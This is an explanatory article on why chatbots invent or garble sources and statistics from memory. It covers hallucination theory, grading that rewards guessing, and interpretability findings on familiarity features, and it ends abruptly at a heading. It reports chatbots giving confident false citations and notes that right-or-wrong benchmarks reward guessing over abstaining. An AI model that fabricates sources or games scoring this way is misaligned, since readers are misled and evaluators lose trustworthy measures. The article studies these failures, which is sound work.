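# How accurate chatbots are when they cite online discussions and statistics from memory

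## What it means for a chatbot to cite a source from memory

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. Chatbots often support an answer by pointing to something specific, such as a forum thread, a paper, a quotation or a survey percentage. A statement that relies on a named or described source in this way is a source-specific claim. A person who makes one has normally seen the source, but a language model can produce the same reference without access to the source because it has learned what citations look like.

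### How a model produces a reference

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it scores every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks one of the highest-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy (2015) illustrates training with a network small enough to follow by hand. Its vocabulary is four letters, h, e, l and o, and it trains on the single word "hello". After the "h", the network at first scores h at 1.0, e at 2.2, l at −3.0 and o at 4.1, so "o" ranks highest even though the correct next letter is "e". Training therefore shifts each of the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, slightly in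 the direction that raises the score of "e" and lowers the others. After one step, "e" might score 2.3. The process repeats until the predictions match the training text.

A setting called temperature controls how far the choice may stray from the top candidate. Karpathy trained another network on Paul Graham's essays. With the temperature near zero, it repeated one phrase endlessly, while higher settings gave more varied text and more mistakes. Commercial chatbots keep some of this randomness. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence about a woman who, instead of turning left, turned, where the next word could be "right", "around" or "back". All three are plausible, so the same question may produce different answers and different references each time.

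No step in this loop checks whether the text is true. The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater stress this point in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. After the words "according to a 2019 thread on", some continuation will always score highest, whether or not the thread exists. Developers later train the model using people's judgments of its outputs, which shifts the scores but leaves the loop unchanged, so the model still produces correct and false references in the same way.

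A model's parametric memory is what it can reproduce because training left it in the weights. The word "memory" can mislead because it suggests a file that the program opens. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* describes the company's models as "learning machines, not databases". A fact repeated on thousands of pages leaves a strong pattern, while an obscure thread may leave very little. Facts that occur exactly once in the training data, known as singletons, are especially difficult for models.

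### Answers with and without a search

A retrieval-free, or closed-book, answer comes from the model's trained weights alone. With retrieval, the system fetches documents, usually by web search, and adds them to the model's input. The model can then copy a title or a figure from those documents. Tying a statement to such a document is called grounding.

How often chatbots search the web varies considerably between products. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Part of the variation comes from instructions that the user never sees. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions from GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 prompts instead of 634. In real ChatGPT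 conversations collected from volunteers, 42,273 of 690,754 exchanges (about 6%) involved a search, and the share was rising. Answering without a search was therefore the norm, but the other 94% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT cited from memory, because many of those exchanges presumably needed no source.

A chatbot that searches the web can still answer partly from memory. Amani and colleagues split searched answers into single claims and compared each claim with the pages the search returned. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in those pages and probably came from parametric memory. An automated judge rated these claims as less factual than the supported ones. Links can also come from memory. About 5% of the addresses that ChatGPT cited in the volunteers' conversations were missing from its search results.

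Users often can't reliably tell whether a chatbot answered from memory or from a search, because the two kinds of answer can look exactly alike. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT "may search the web automatically" and that answers that use a search "may include citations", so an answer without links may still rely on a search. Conversely, *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) found that chatbots in search mode visited no website for 15.6% of responses, and that 30% of responses gave no citations. Google's Gemini usually answered without opening an outside site even with its search tool switched on. These figures describe products of 2025, and companies often change such settings.

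### One invented claim, taken apart

The following example is invented. Someone asks a chatbot whether a certain espresso machine is worth its price. The answer advises against it, on the ground that in a 2019 thread on Reddit, a large discussion site, 62% of commenters regretted the purchase. For that sentence to hold, five things must be true:

1. The thread exists.
2. It dates from 2019, and it is on Reddit.
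3. Somebody counted. Reddit keeps no tally of regret, so a person would have had to read the comments, sort them and decide what to do with the lukewarm ones.
4. The count came to 62%. Thirty-one commenters out of fifty would give that figure; no number of commenters out of ten would.
5. The thread supports the conclusion. Even an exact count describes only the people who chose to comment, and disappointed buyers may be more inclined to do so than contented ones.

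The third condition is the easiest to overlook. A percentage looks like a survey result, so a reader who finds the thread may not ask who calculated the figure.

If there is no such thread, the chatbot has produced a fabricated source. If the thread is real but dates from 2021, or appeared on another site, the chatbot has produced a garbled source, which is a real source with wrong details. If the thread exists as cited but most of the commenters liked the machine, or nobody counted anything, the answer contains a misattributed claim, which is a claim credited to a real source that does not support it. One sentence can contain both a garbled source and a misattributed claim. A statement can also be true even if its source is fabricated, since most buyers may in fact regret the machine.

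Fabrication and misattribution both appeared in one court filing in 2026. The chief justice of Georgia's Supreme Court noted at least five fictitious citations in the filing and five others that did not support the point at issue, according to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*. A prosecutor later admitted that they had not verified AI-generated research behind the filing.

These errors can be hard to tell apart in practice. Galactica, a scientific model that Meta released and withdrew in November 2022, cited a fictitious paper by a real author who worked in the relevant field. Most people would call that paper fabricated, but two careful checkers might disagree about a reference with the right author, nearly the right title and the wrong year. People also delete forum threads, so Amani and colleagues separate dead links and unverifiable ones from invented ones. The fabrication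 rate, the share of cited sources that do not exist, therefore depends on what the checkers counted as nonexistent. It also depends on how many citations they started from, and it excludes misattributed claims.

### Facts without provenance

Provenance is the record of where a piece of knowledge came from. Ordinary training of a language model adjusts the model's weights without recording which page caused each adjustment. In Karpathy's account, each training step moves all the weights a little, and the next step moves the same weights again. OpenAI likewise describes parameters that shift slightly to reflect patterns, with no stored copies of the text.

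A model predicts the name of a source the same way it predicts any other text. It would probably link a claim to its source only to the extent that the two appeared together often enough in training for it to learn the connection. Suppose hundreds of scattered Reddit comments complain about an espresso machine. The model could learn from them to say, fairly accurately, that many buyers regret the purchase, but retain no trace of any particular thread. If a user then asks for a source, the model can produce the claim and the general form of a Reddit reference from its weights, then generate the remaining details token by token.

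Shao (2025) points out in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that developers disclose little about what data they use and how the data shape a model, which makes it hard to explain why a model gave a particular output. So when a chatbot gives a correct figure and a correct source without searching, people outside the company usually cannot tell whether the model learned the figure from that source, from someone else who quoted it, or from neither.

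### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

People usually call a plausible but false statement produced by a model a hallucination. The term predates chatbots. LIMSWiki traces it to a 1986 doctoral thesis, and computer vision researchers later used it for adding detail to low-resolution pictures of faces. Karpathy applied it to a reference in 2015, after a small network he had trained on raw Wikipedia text produced a link to a Yahoo page. He wrote that the address "doesn't actually exist, the model just hallucinated it". The network also made up timestamps and identification numbers, though it closed its brackets correctly. Another of his networks, trained on Paul Graham's essays, put a footnote number into its rambling prose, as though a note supported it.

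Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to the term "hallucination" because it means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing false details without recognizing them as false or meaning to deceive, though they grant that fewer people know the word.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. In their Scientific American article, they argue that "hallucination" misinforms the public about how the technology works, encourages people to see a mind in the machine, and helps shift blame away from programmers and users. Their term usefully covers true outputs as well as false ones, since the same process produces both. A weakness is that not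 caring is ordinarily an attitude, and they say themselves that ChatGPT cannot care about anything. They also see little reason to think that a model's outputs connect to any internal representation, which experiments on the insides of models can test. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all three words because they argue that none of them helps anyone understand the errors better.

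Switching to the word "confabulation" has not produced an agreed definition. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the right target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes the wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for answers that stay wrong however one rephrases the question. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if some rephrasing or change of settings produces the right answer, so the wrong answers about sotorasib would not be confabulations under their definition.

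Studies also define "hallucination" differently. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Some studies count "I don't know" as a hallucination, although that answer misleads nobody. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the word to mean a plausible falsehood. That definition is enough for discussing invented sources, as long as it is clear how each study counts hallucinations.

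### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers can show mathematically that some errors follow from the way chatbots are trained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that training would lead to errors even if the training text contained none, but this does not give the error rate of any particular chatbot. Researchers can also measure whether something in a model's internal activity distinguishes familiar sources from unfamiliar ones, but only in models whose internals they can access. Controlled experiments with fixed prompts do give an error rate, but only for the models, topics and wording tested. One user's report of an invented thread, if accurate, proves that the error occurs but not how often. Audits of papers and court filings find only the errors that nobody corrected beforehand, and some of these may be human mistakes. Only studies of readers can show whether people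 believe doubtful citations or check them. Trials of remedies compare a chatbot with and without some change, and they have to count refusals as well as mistakes, because a chatbot can avoid fabricating sources by refusing to answer.

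## Theory: why training produces plausible sources that do not exist

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports a small test in which three chatbots had to name the computer scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation without searching the web. Kalai wrote "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT gave the right university but the wrong year, 2002, and the wrong title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek and Llama gave other wrong titles and years, and placed the work at Harvard and MIT. All three titles were plausible for a thesis in the field.

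Kalai has also tried to explain such answers mathematically. Two theorems he coauthored concern base models, which have only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They do not cover post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into a chatbot.

### Estimating what the training text left out

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves the earlier theorem. The theorem builds on the old statistical problem of estimating from a sample how much the sample has missed. I. J. Good published a solution in 1953 that drew on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of items that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size.

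Suppose a sample contains ten mentions of forum threads: five of thread A, two of thread B, and one each of threads C, D and E. The estimate is 3/10, so there is roughly a 30% chance that the next mention will be of a thread missing from the sample. Singletons matter because removing a mention of C, D or E leaves nine mentions that don't include that thread, whereas removing a mention of A or B leaves at least one other mention of it. This means that three of the ten mentions are of threads that don't appear in the other nine. The estimate is 30%, not 60%, because it divides the three singletons by the ten mentions rather than the five threads.

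Ten items give only a crude estimate, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Kalai and Vempala apply the method to training text and call the result the monofact rate:

MF = (number of facts appearing exactly once in the training data) / n

Here n is the number of training documents.

### Why a calibrated model fills the gap with falsehoods

The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala's example is what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where and why. They call any such statement a factoid, whether it is true or false. The inequality 17 < 252,395 is not a factoid, because anyone who knows arithmetic can check it.

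They make four assumptions:

1. Each document contains at most one factoid.
2. The training text contains no falsehoods.
3. False factoids vastly outnumber true ones.
4. Once training is over, all the factoids that were missing from the training text are equally likely to be true.

Real training text contains plenty of errors, so the second assumption is generous to the model.

The argument also requires the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Kalai and Vempala group the factoids that a model produces with similar probability. The model is calibrated if each group turns up in real text about as often as in the model's output. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration because it rewards matching the frequencies of real text.

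Suppose that 30% of the factoids in fresh text would be absent from the training text. At least about 30% of the factoids that a calibrated model generates must then also be absent from its training text. Among all possible factoids absent from the training text, false ones far outnumber true ones, and the model cannot distinguish between them. Nearly all of that 30% will therefore be false.

The formal version, for a world that meets the four assumptions and a related condition on probabilities, is:

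g(H) ≥ MF − Mis_b(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

- g(H) is the hallucination rate, the probability that a factoid from the model is false. H is the set of false factoids and g is the model's distribution over factoids.
- MF is the monofact rate.
- Mis_b(g, p) is miscalibration, a number from 0 to 1. It measures the distance between g and p, the distribution of factoids in real text, after sorting the factoids into b groups by the probability that the model gives them.
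- s measures how rare truth is. There are at most e^(−s) true factoids for every false one.
- δ is the permitted chance of failure, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
- n is again the number of training documents.

If 100 million documents contain one factoid each, and 30 million of those factoids occur only once, MF is 0.30. With a 1% chance of failure and a million false factoids for every true one, the third term is 0.0003 and the fourth is about 0.0006. A perfectly calibrated model would then produce falsehoods at least 29.9% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.05, the minimum drops to 24.9%.

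Kalai and Vempala show that the floor on the hallucination rate cannot be much higher in general. They construct an artificial model that mostly repeats facts from its training text and otherwise picks an unseen factoid at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than MF. But a calibrated model can still be bad. For example, a model that chose among all factoids with equal probability would be calibrated, but nearly everything it produced would be false.

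### Much-cited papers and one-off threads

The bound applies separately to each type of fact, and Kalai and Vempala name article references and social media posts as two such types. They expect few references to be singletons, because people publish to be noticed. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. The main exceptions are very recent papers. They conclude that invented book and article titles are not statistically necessary, although these were the best-known hallucinations at the time.

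They assume, without counting, that half of posts about who ate what occur exactly once. A calibrated model would then get about half of such statements wrong. They also give reasons to expect many facts to appear only once, even in a corpus that covers the whole web. Meeting notes and ordinary posts contain unremarkable facts that nobody repeats, and the people who assemble training text work hard to remove duplicates.

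Neither theorem deals with citations of forum threads, but their logic suggests that a base model should invent threads more readily than famous papers. A famous paper's title, authors and year appear together in thousands of reference lists, while a typical thread's title, date and address may appear together only on the thread's own page, which may not be in the training text at all. The risk should be lower for threads that newspapers wrote about, because their details are repeated elsewhere.

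The fourth assumption fits threads badly, however, because thread titles follow patterns. So many people have asked whether some espresso machine is worth the money that a made-up title could match a real thread by luck. The date and address would probably still be wrong, which would make the source garbled rather than fabricated.

Percentages are even harder to get right. If nobody counted how many commenters regretted buying the machine, the training text contains no correct figure to learn, however often people mention the thread.

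### Why writing valid text is harder than checking it

The second theorem, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, covers errors of any kind. Kalai and Vempala wrote the paper with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, where Kalai now also works. They turn the problem of writing valid text into the easier one of recognizing it. If a model can't tell valid answers from errors, it can't reliably produce only valid ones.

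Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution p, and half are errors picked at random from E. For each item, the question is whether the text is valid. A base model can take this quiz without any extra training. One looks up the probability p̂(x) that the model gives to a text x, and counts the model's answer as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that:

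err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that consists of errors.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items that the model gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is tiny for most kinds of fact.
- δ now stands for a form of miscalibration, not a chance of failure. It is the difference between the total probability that p̂ and p give to the texts above the threshold.

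The factor of 2 comes from the two possible mistakes in the quiz. If the model accepts an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the model rejects a valid text, it gives that text a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model gives texts below the threshold the same total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since there are only |V| of them, and errors make up the rest.

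A model that gets 10% of the quiz wrong will therefore produce errors in at least about 20% of its output. Base models rarely misspell words because correct spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. For a birthday that never appeared in the training text, the model is close to guessing, so it gets about half of the quiz wrong and its error rate can approach 100%.

After pretraining, δ should be small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions. Training that has settled at a good solution should already have made that adjustment.

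### The singleton bound at 100 million items

The paper then applies the result to arbitrary facts. Each question, or prompt, has one correct answer chosen at random, and "I don't know" always counts as valid. A question is a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data with an actual answer. The singleton rate is sr = |S|/N, where |S| is the number of singletons and N is the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%:

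err ≥ sr − 2/min_c|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E_c is the set of wrong answers to prompt c, and min_c|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set. The other symbols mean the same as before.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in Nature in 2026, contains the full proof. If the training text never answers a question, the model's output can't depend on the answer, so one can treat the correct answer as if it were drawn only after training. The model's expected error on that question in the quiz is then one half, whatever the model does. The third term is a rounded form of 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ is the permitted chance of failure. With γ at 1%, the constant part of the numerator is 6 ln 300, or about 34.2, which the proof rounds up to 35.

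In an invented example, each question is about the day of the year on which a thread began, so it has 364 wrong answers. The training text contains 100 million answers to such questions, and 20 million of them are the only answer to their question, so the singleton rate is 0.20. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055, and the third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.0146. Subtracting both from the singleton rate gives a floor of 18.0% if the model is calibrated.

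The theorem also gives a ceiling for the best that a calibrated model can do. Some efficient method of training achieves:

err ≤ sr − sr/(max_c|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

In the example this is about 20.1%, so the best possible calibrated model gets between 18.0% and 20.1% of the questions wrong. The floor depends heavily on the size of the corpus. With a million examples and the same singleton rate, it would be only about 7.7%. With 10,000, the third term alone would be 0.90 and the bound would be uninformative.

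The method behind the ceiling memorizes every answer in the training text, including those that appear once, and makes all its mistakes on questions that the text never answered. Singletons indicate how many such questions there are, so the result does not predict that models get the singletons themselves wrong. Real models may also fail to retain a fact from a single appearance, which would add errors. The 20% is an average over questions asked as often as they come up in the training distribution, so someone who asks mainly about obscure threads should expect a higher error rate.

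### Why models also invent papers that appear often

Singletons can't explain the invention of well-documented papers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledge that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations despite a presumably low singleton rate. This does not contradict the theorem, which sets a minimum and leaves room for other causes. They suggest that the network is a poor way to store such facts, and less reliable than a database of titles built from the same text. Their formula for this case is:

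err ≥ 2 · opt(G) − max_c|V_c|/min_c|E_c| − δ

Here G is the family of quiz-takers that one can build from a given type of model, opt(G) is the lowest error rate any of them achieves, and V_c is the set of valid answers to prompt c. If even the best quiz-taker in G confuses real references with false ones, the model will produce false ones. Calculating a number from this formula requires knowing opt(G), which the paper doesn't estimate for references.

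*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from memory limits. It argues that a model that uses limited memory as efficiently as possible must give some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. The outputs of a small network with 15,145 weights roughly matched this prediction. When training made the network more confident in facts, more non-facts also moved into the high-confidence range. The argument does not depend on how often a fact appears in the training data, so it could also apply to famous papers. However, the network tested was far smaller than the models behind chatbots.

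### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A base model's errors would matter less if post-training taught it to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. The second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* tries to explain why this has only partly happened. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined grade answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

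The proposed remedy is to put the cost of an error in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability q of being right, the expected score of a guess is:

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The table shows the expected score at three levels of confidence.

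| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Guess, 5% confident | Guess, 60% confident | Guess, 80% confident | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.50 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the Nature version.)

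A model with 5% confidence that a thread exists has the higher expected score if it names the thread under ordinary grading and abstains under all the other rules. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still raises the expected score when a search finds nothing.

To test the effect of grading, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple remedy to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Gemini's share of correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, and its published scores imply that its share of wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. The other three models also made fewer errors but lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy for all four.

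When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the remedy raised the scores of all four models. At a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The gains at zero penalty were smaller and came from a different version of the remedy, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. Stating the rule without the remedy makes models abstain more, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by declining every question.

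These results show that accuracy scores can penalize a useful remedy, but not whether developers have rejected remedies for that reason or how many of today's hallucinations come from grading. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions, so the proposed tests are less like ordinary use.

### Tests of the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and hallucinations by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were IMDb film entries, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 entries and then generated another 10,000. As the share of singletons in the training data (the monofact rate) rose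 from 0% to 100%, the share of generated entries that were false rose nearly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

A calibrated model should have reached about 100%. The gap doesn't refute the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the monofact rate. But Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide to which quantities should move together, without strictly checking it, and found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data.

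They then fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again went with fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%, without raising the error rate on direct questions. In both GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucinations, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8% to 10%. Most current chatbots use a decoder-only network, as GPT-2 does, so the larger reduction may not carry over to them.

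The experiments support the direction of the prediction in small models, but they do not count singletons in a commercial chatbot's training text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the theory would let researchers estimate hallucination rates from simple statistics of the training data if the model is sufficiently well calibrated. Outsiders lack the data to do this for most commercial chatbots. The test was also not entirely independent. Its listed reviewers are "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", whose initials and employers match Kalai and Vempala, and Miao and Kearns thank both men for discussions.

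### Abstention, calibration and the dispute over inevitability

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is weaker than the title suggests. A model that always replies "I don't know" never invents a source. It is useless, but it is consistent with both theorems because it is badly calibrated in their sense. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a slightly more useful example, a system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers that abstains on everything else. OpenAI's web summary of the paper accordingly rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, but it also says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

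OpenAI's data show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with a trade-off in which post-training worsens calibration but reduces hallucinations, though they point out that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration. According to the summary of Vempala's December 2025 talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, post-training destroys calibration and encourages confident guesses. Both accounts can be true, because a model can become less calibrated either by holding back on facts it never learned or by becoming overconfident about them. Only holding back reduces invented sources.

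Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, doubt that calibration is the central issue. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. If all the training data are true, every hallucination must involve innovation. Under the main assumptions of the earlier theorem, they prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops producing new statements, and more training data alone won't remove hallucinations as long as the model still produces them. Their framework leaves out prompts and counts every statement outside the true distribution as false. The result still fits claims about specific sources fairly well, because a chatbot that cites a source for a new argument is often pairing a claim and a source that never appeared together in training.

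*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) disputes the idea that hallucinations result mainly from badly designed tests. They argue that the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, is a "coherence engine" that completes patterns and has no representation of facts or objects. On this view, hallucination results from how the model works, and better grading can't correct it.

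The criticism does not apply to the first part of the 2025 argument, which derives errors from pretraining, before grading has any influence. That derivation holds for any kind of model, not only transformers. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues still describe hallucination as an unintended product of training and evaluation, not an inherent defect of language models. But their counterexample, a system with a calculator and a list of answers, does not settle the dispute, because that system is not a transformer. Their remedy for SimpleQA reduced errors in real chatbots, but it worked by comparing finished answers. Better incentives can make a model abstain at the right moments only if something in the model distinguishes learned sources from invented ones.

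## Inside the model: how it registers whether it knows a source

Several language models have internal signals that distinguish what they have learned from what they have not. Researchers find these signals in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a question and producing the next token. The best-understood signals indicate whether a name is familiar. A name can be familiar to a model that has not learned a particular paper or thread, and this seems to cause at least one kind of citation error.

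### The default "can't answer" circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated functions, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximates the original's neurons with 30 million "features". Each feature is active on few inputs, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a sport or Michael Jordan. For a given prompt, they graphed which features strengthened or weakened which others. They then tested the graph by changing the same features in the original model.

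One test used the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued it with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model wrote an apology, stating that it had no definitive record of him. A group of features that the researchers labeled "can't answer" produced the apology. The chat format alone activates this group, so the model's default response to any question is to decline. A second group, labeled "unknown name", strengthens the first.

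In the Michael Jordan prompt, the features that represent Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

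Some interventions failed, such as activating the "unknown name" features to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name and a wrong title

The researchers then asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, the computer scientist whose small network generated a nonexistent Yahoo link in 2015. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not write it, so the answer is a garbled source. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

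According to the analysis, the error came about as follows:

1. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features, though more weakly than Jordan's had.
2. Those features suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features.
3. With the refusal out of the way, the model had to produce some title. A well-known paper on deep learning is a reasonable guess for a deep learning researcher.

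Interventions on these features supported this account. When the researchers strongly suppressed the familiarity features in the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. When they activated the familiarity features in the Batson prompt, the model made up an answer, and the effect grew with the strength of the activation.

In this example, the circuit responded to the person's name, not to the link between the name and a title. The riskiest names may therefore be those familiar enough to suppress the refusal but whose publications the model has barely learned. Something similar could happen with forum threads, since "Reddit" and the name of a popular espresso machine are familiar to any chatbot, but the study did not test this.

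The evidence is also narrow. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuit even for prompts of a few dozen words, and that the method captures only a fraction of the computation. Writing a page with a dozen references is a much longer task for a chatbot than naming one paper. Partial results of this kind are common in the field. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind turned from reverse-engineering whole models to work it can test on practical tasks.

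### The same signal in open models

Neel Nanda also worked on an earlier study of familiarity, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). It examined two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had each model complete facts about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

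They then split the models' activations into features and gave each feature a score:

s = f_known − f_unknown

Here f_known is the share of known entities on which the feature is active, and f_unknown is the share of unknown ones. A score near 1 means the feature responds almost only to known entities. To find features that weren't specific to one type of entity, such as films, the researchers chose those whose lowest score across the four types was highest. The best ones were in the middle layers. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The model was therefore sensitive to quite small changes to a real title, although the data included no papers or threads.

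The researchers next asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often than usual. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

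The study also partly explains what happens next. Some components, called attention heads, normally copy facts from the position of the name to the position where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these heads draw less on the name, even for known names.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features with tools trained on the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Apparently, pretraining creates the signal and post-training connects it to refusal. This matters for the dispute over better grading because it gives post-training an existing signal to use.

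A model may contain the signal and still describe its own knowledge inaccurately. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether it was sure it knew an entity, its answers leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they also found an uncertainty feature that was active before the answer began and predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.73 is better than guessing, but a filter built on this feature would miss many errors.

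### Neurons that predict a wrong reference

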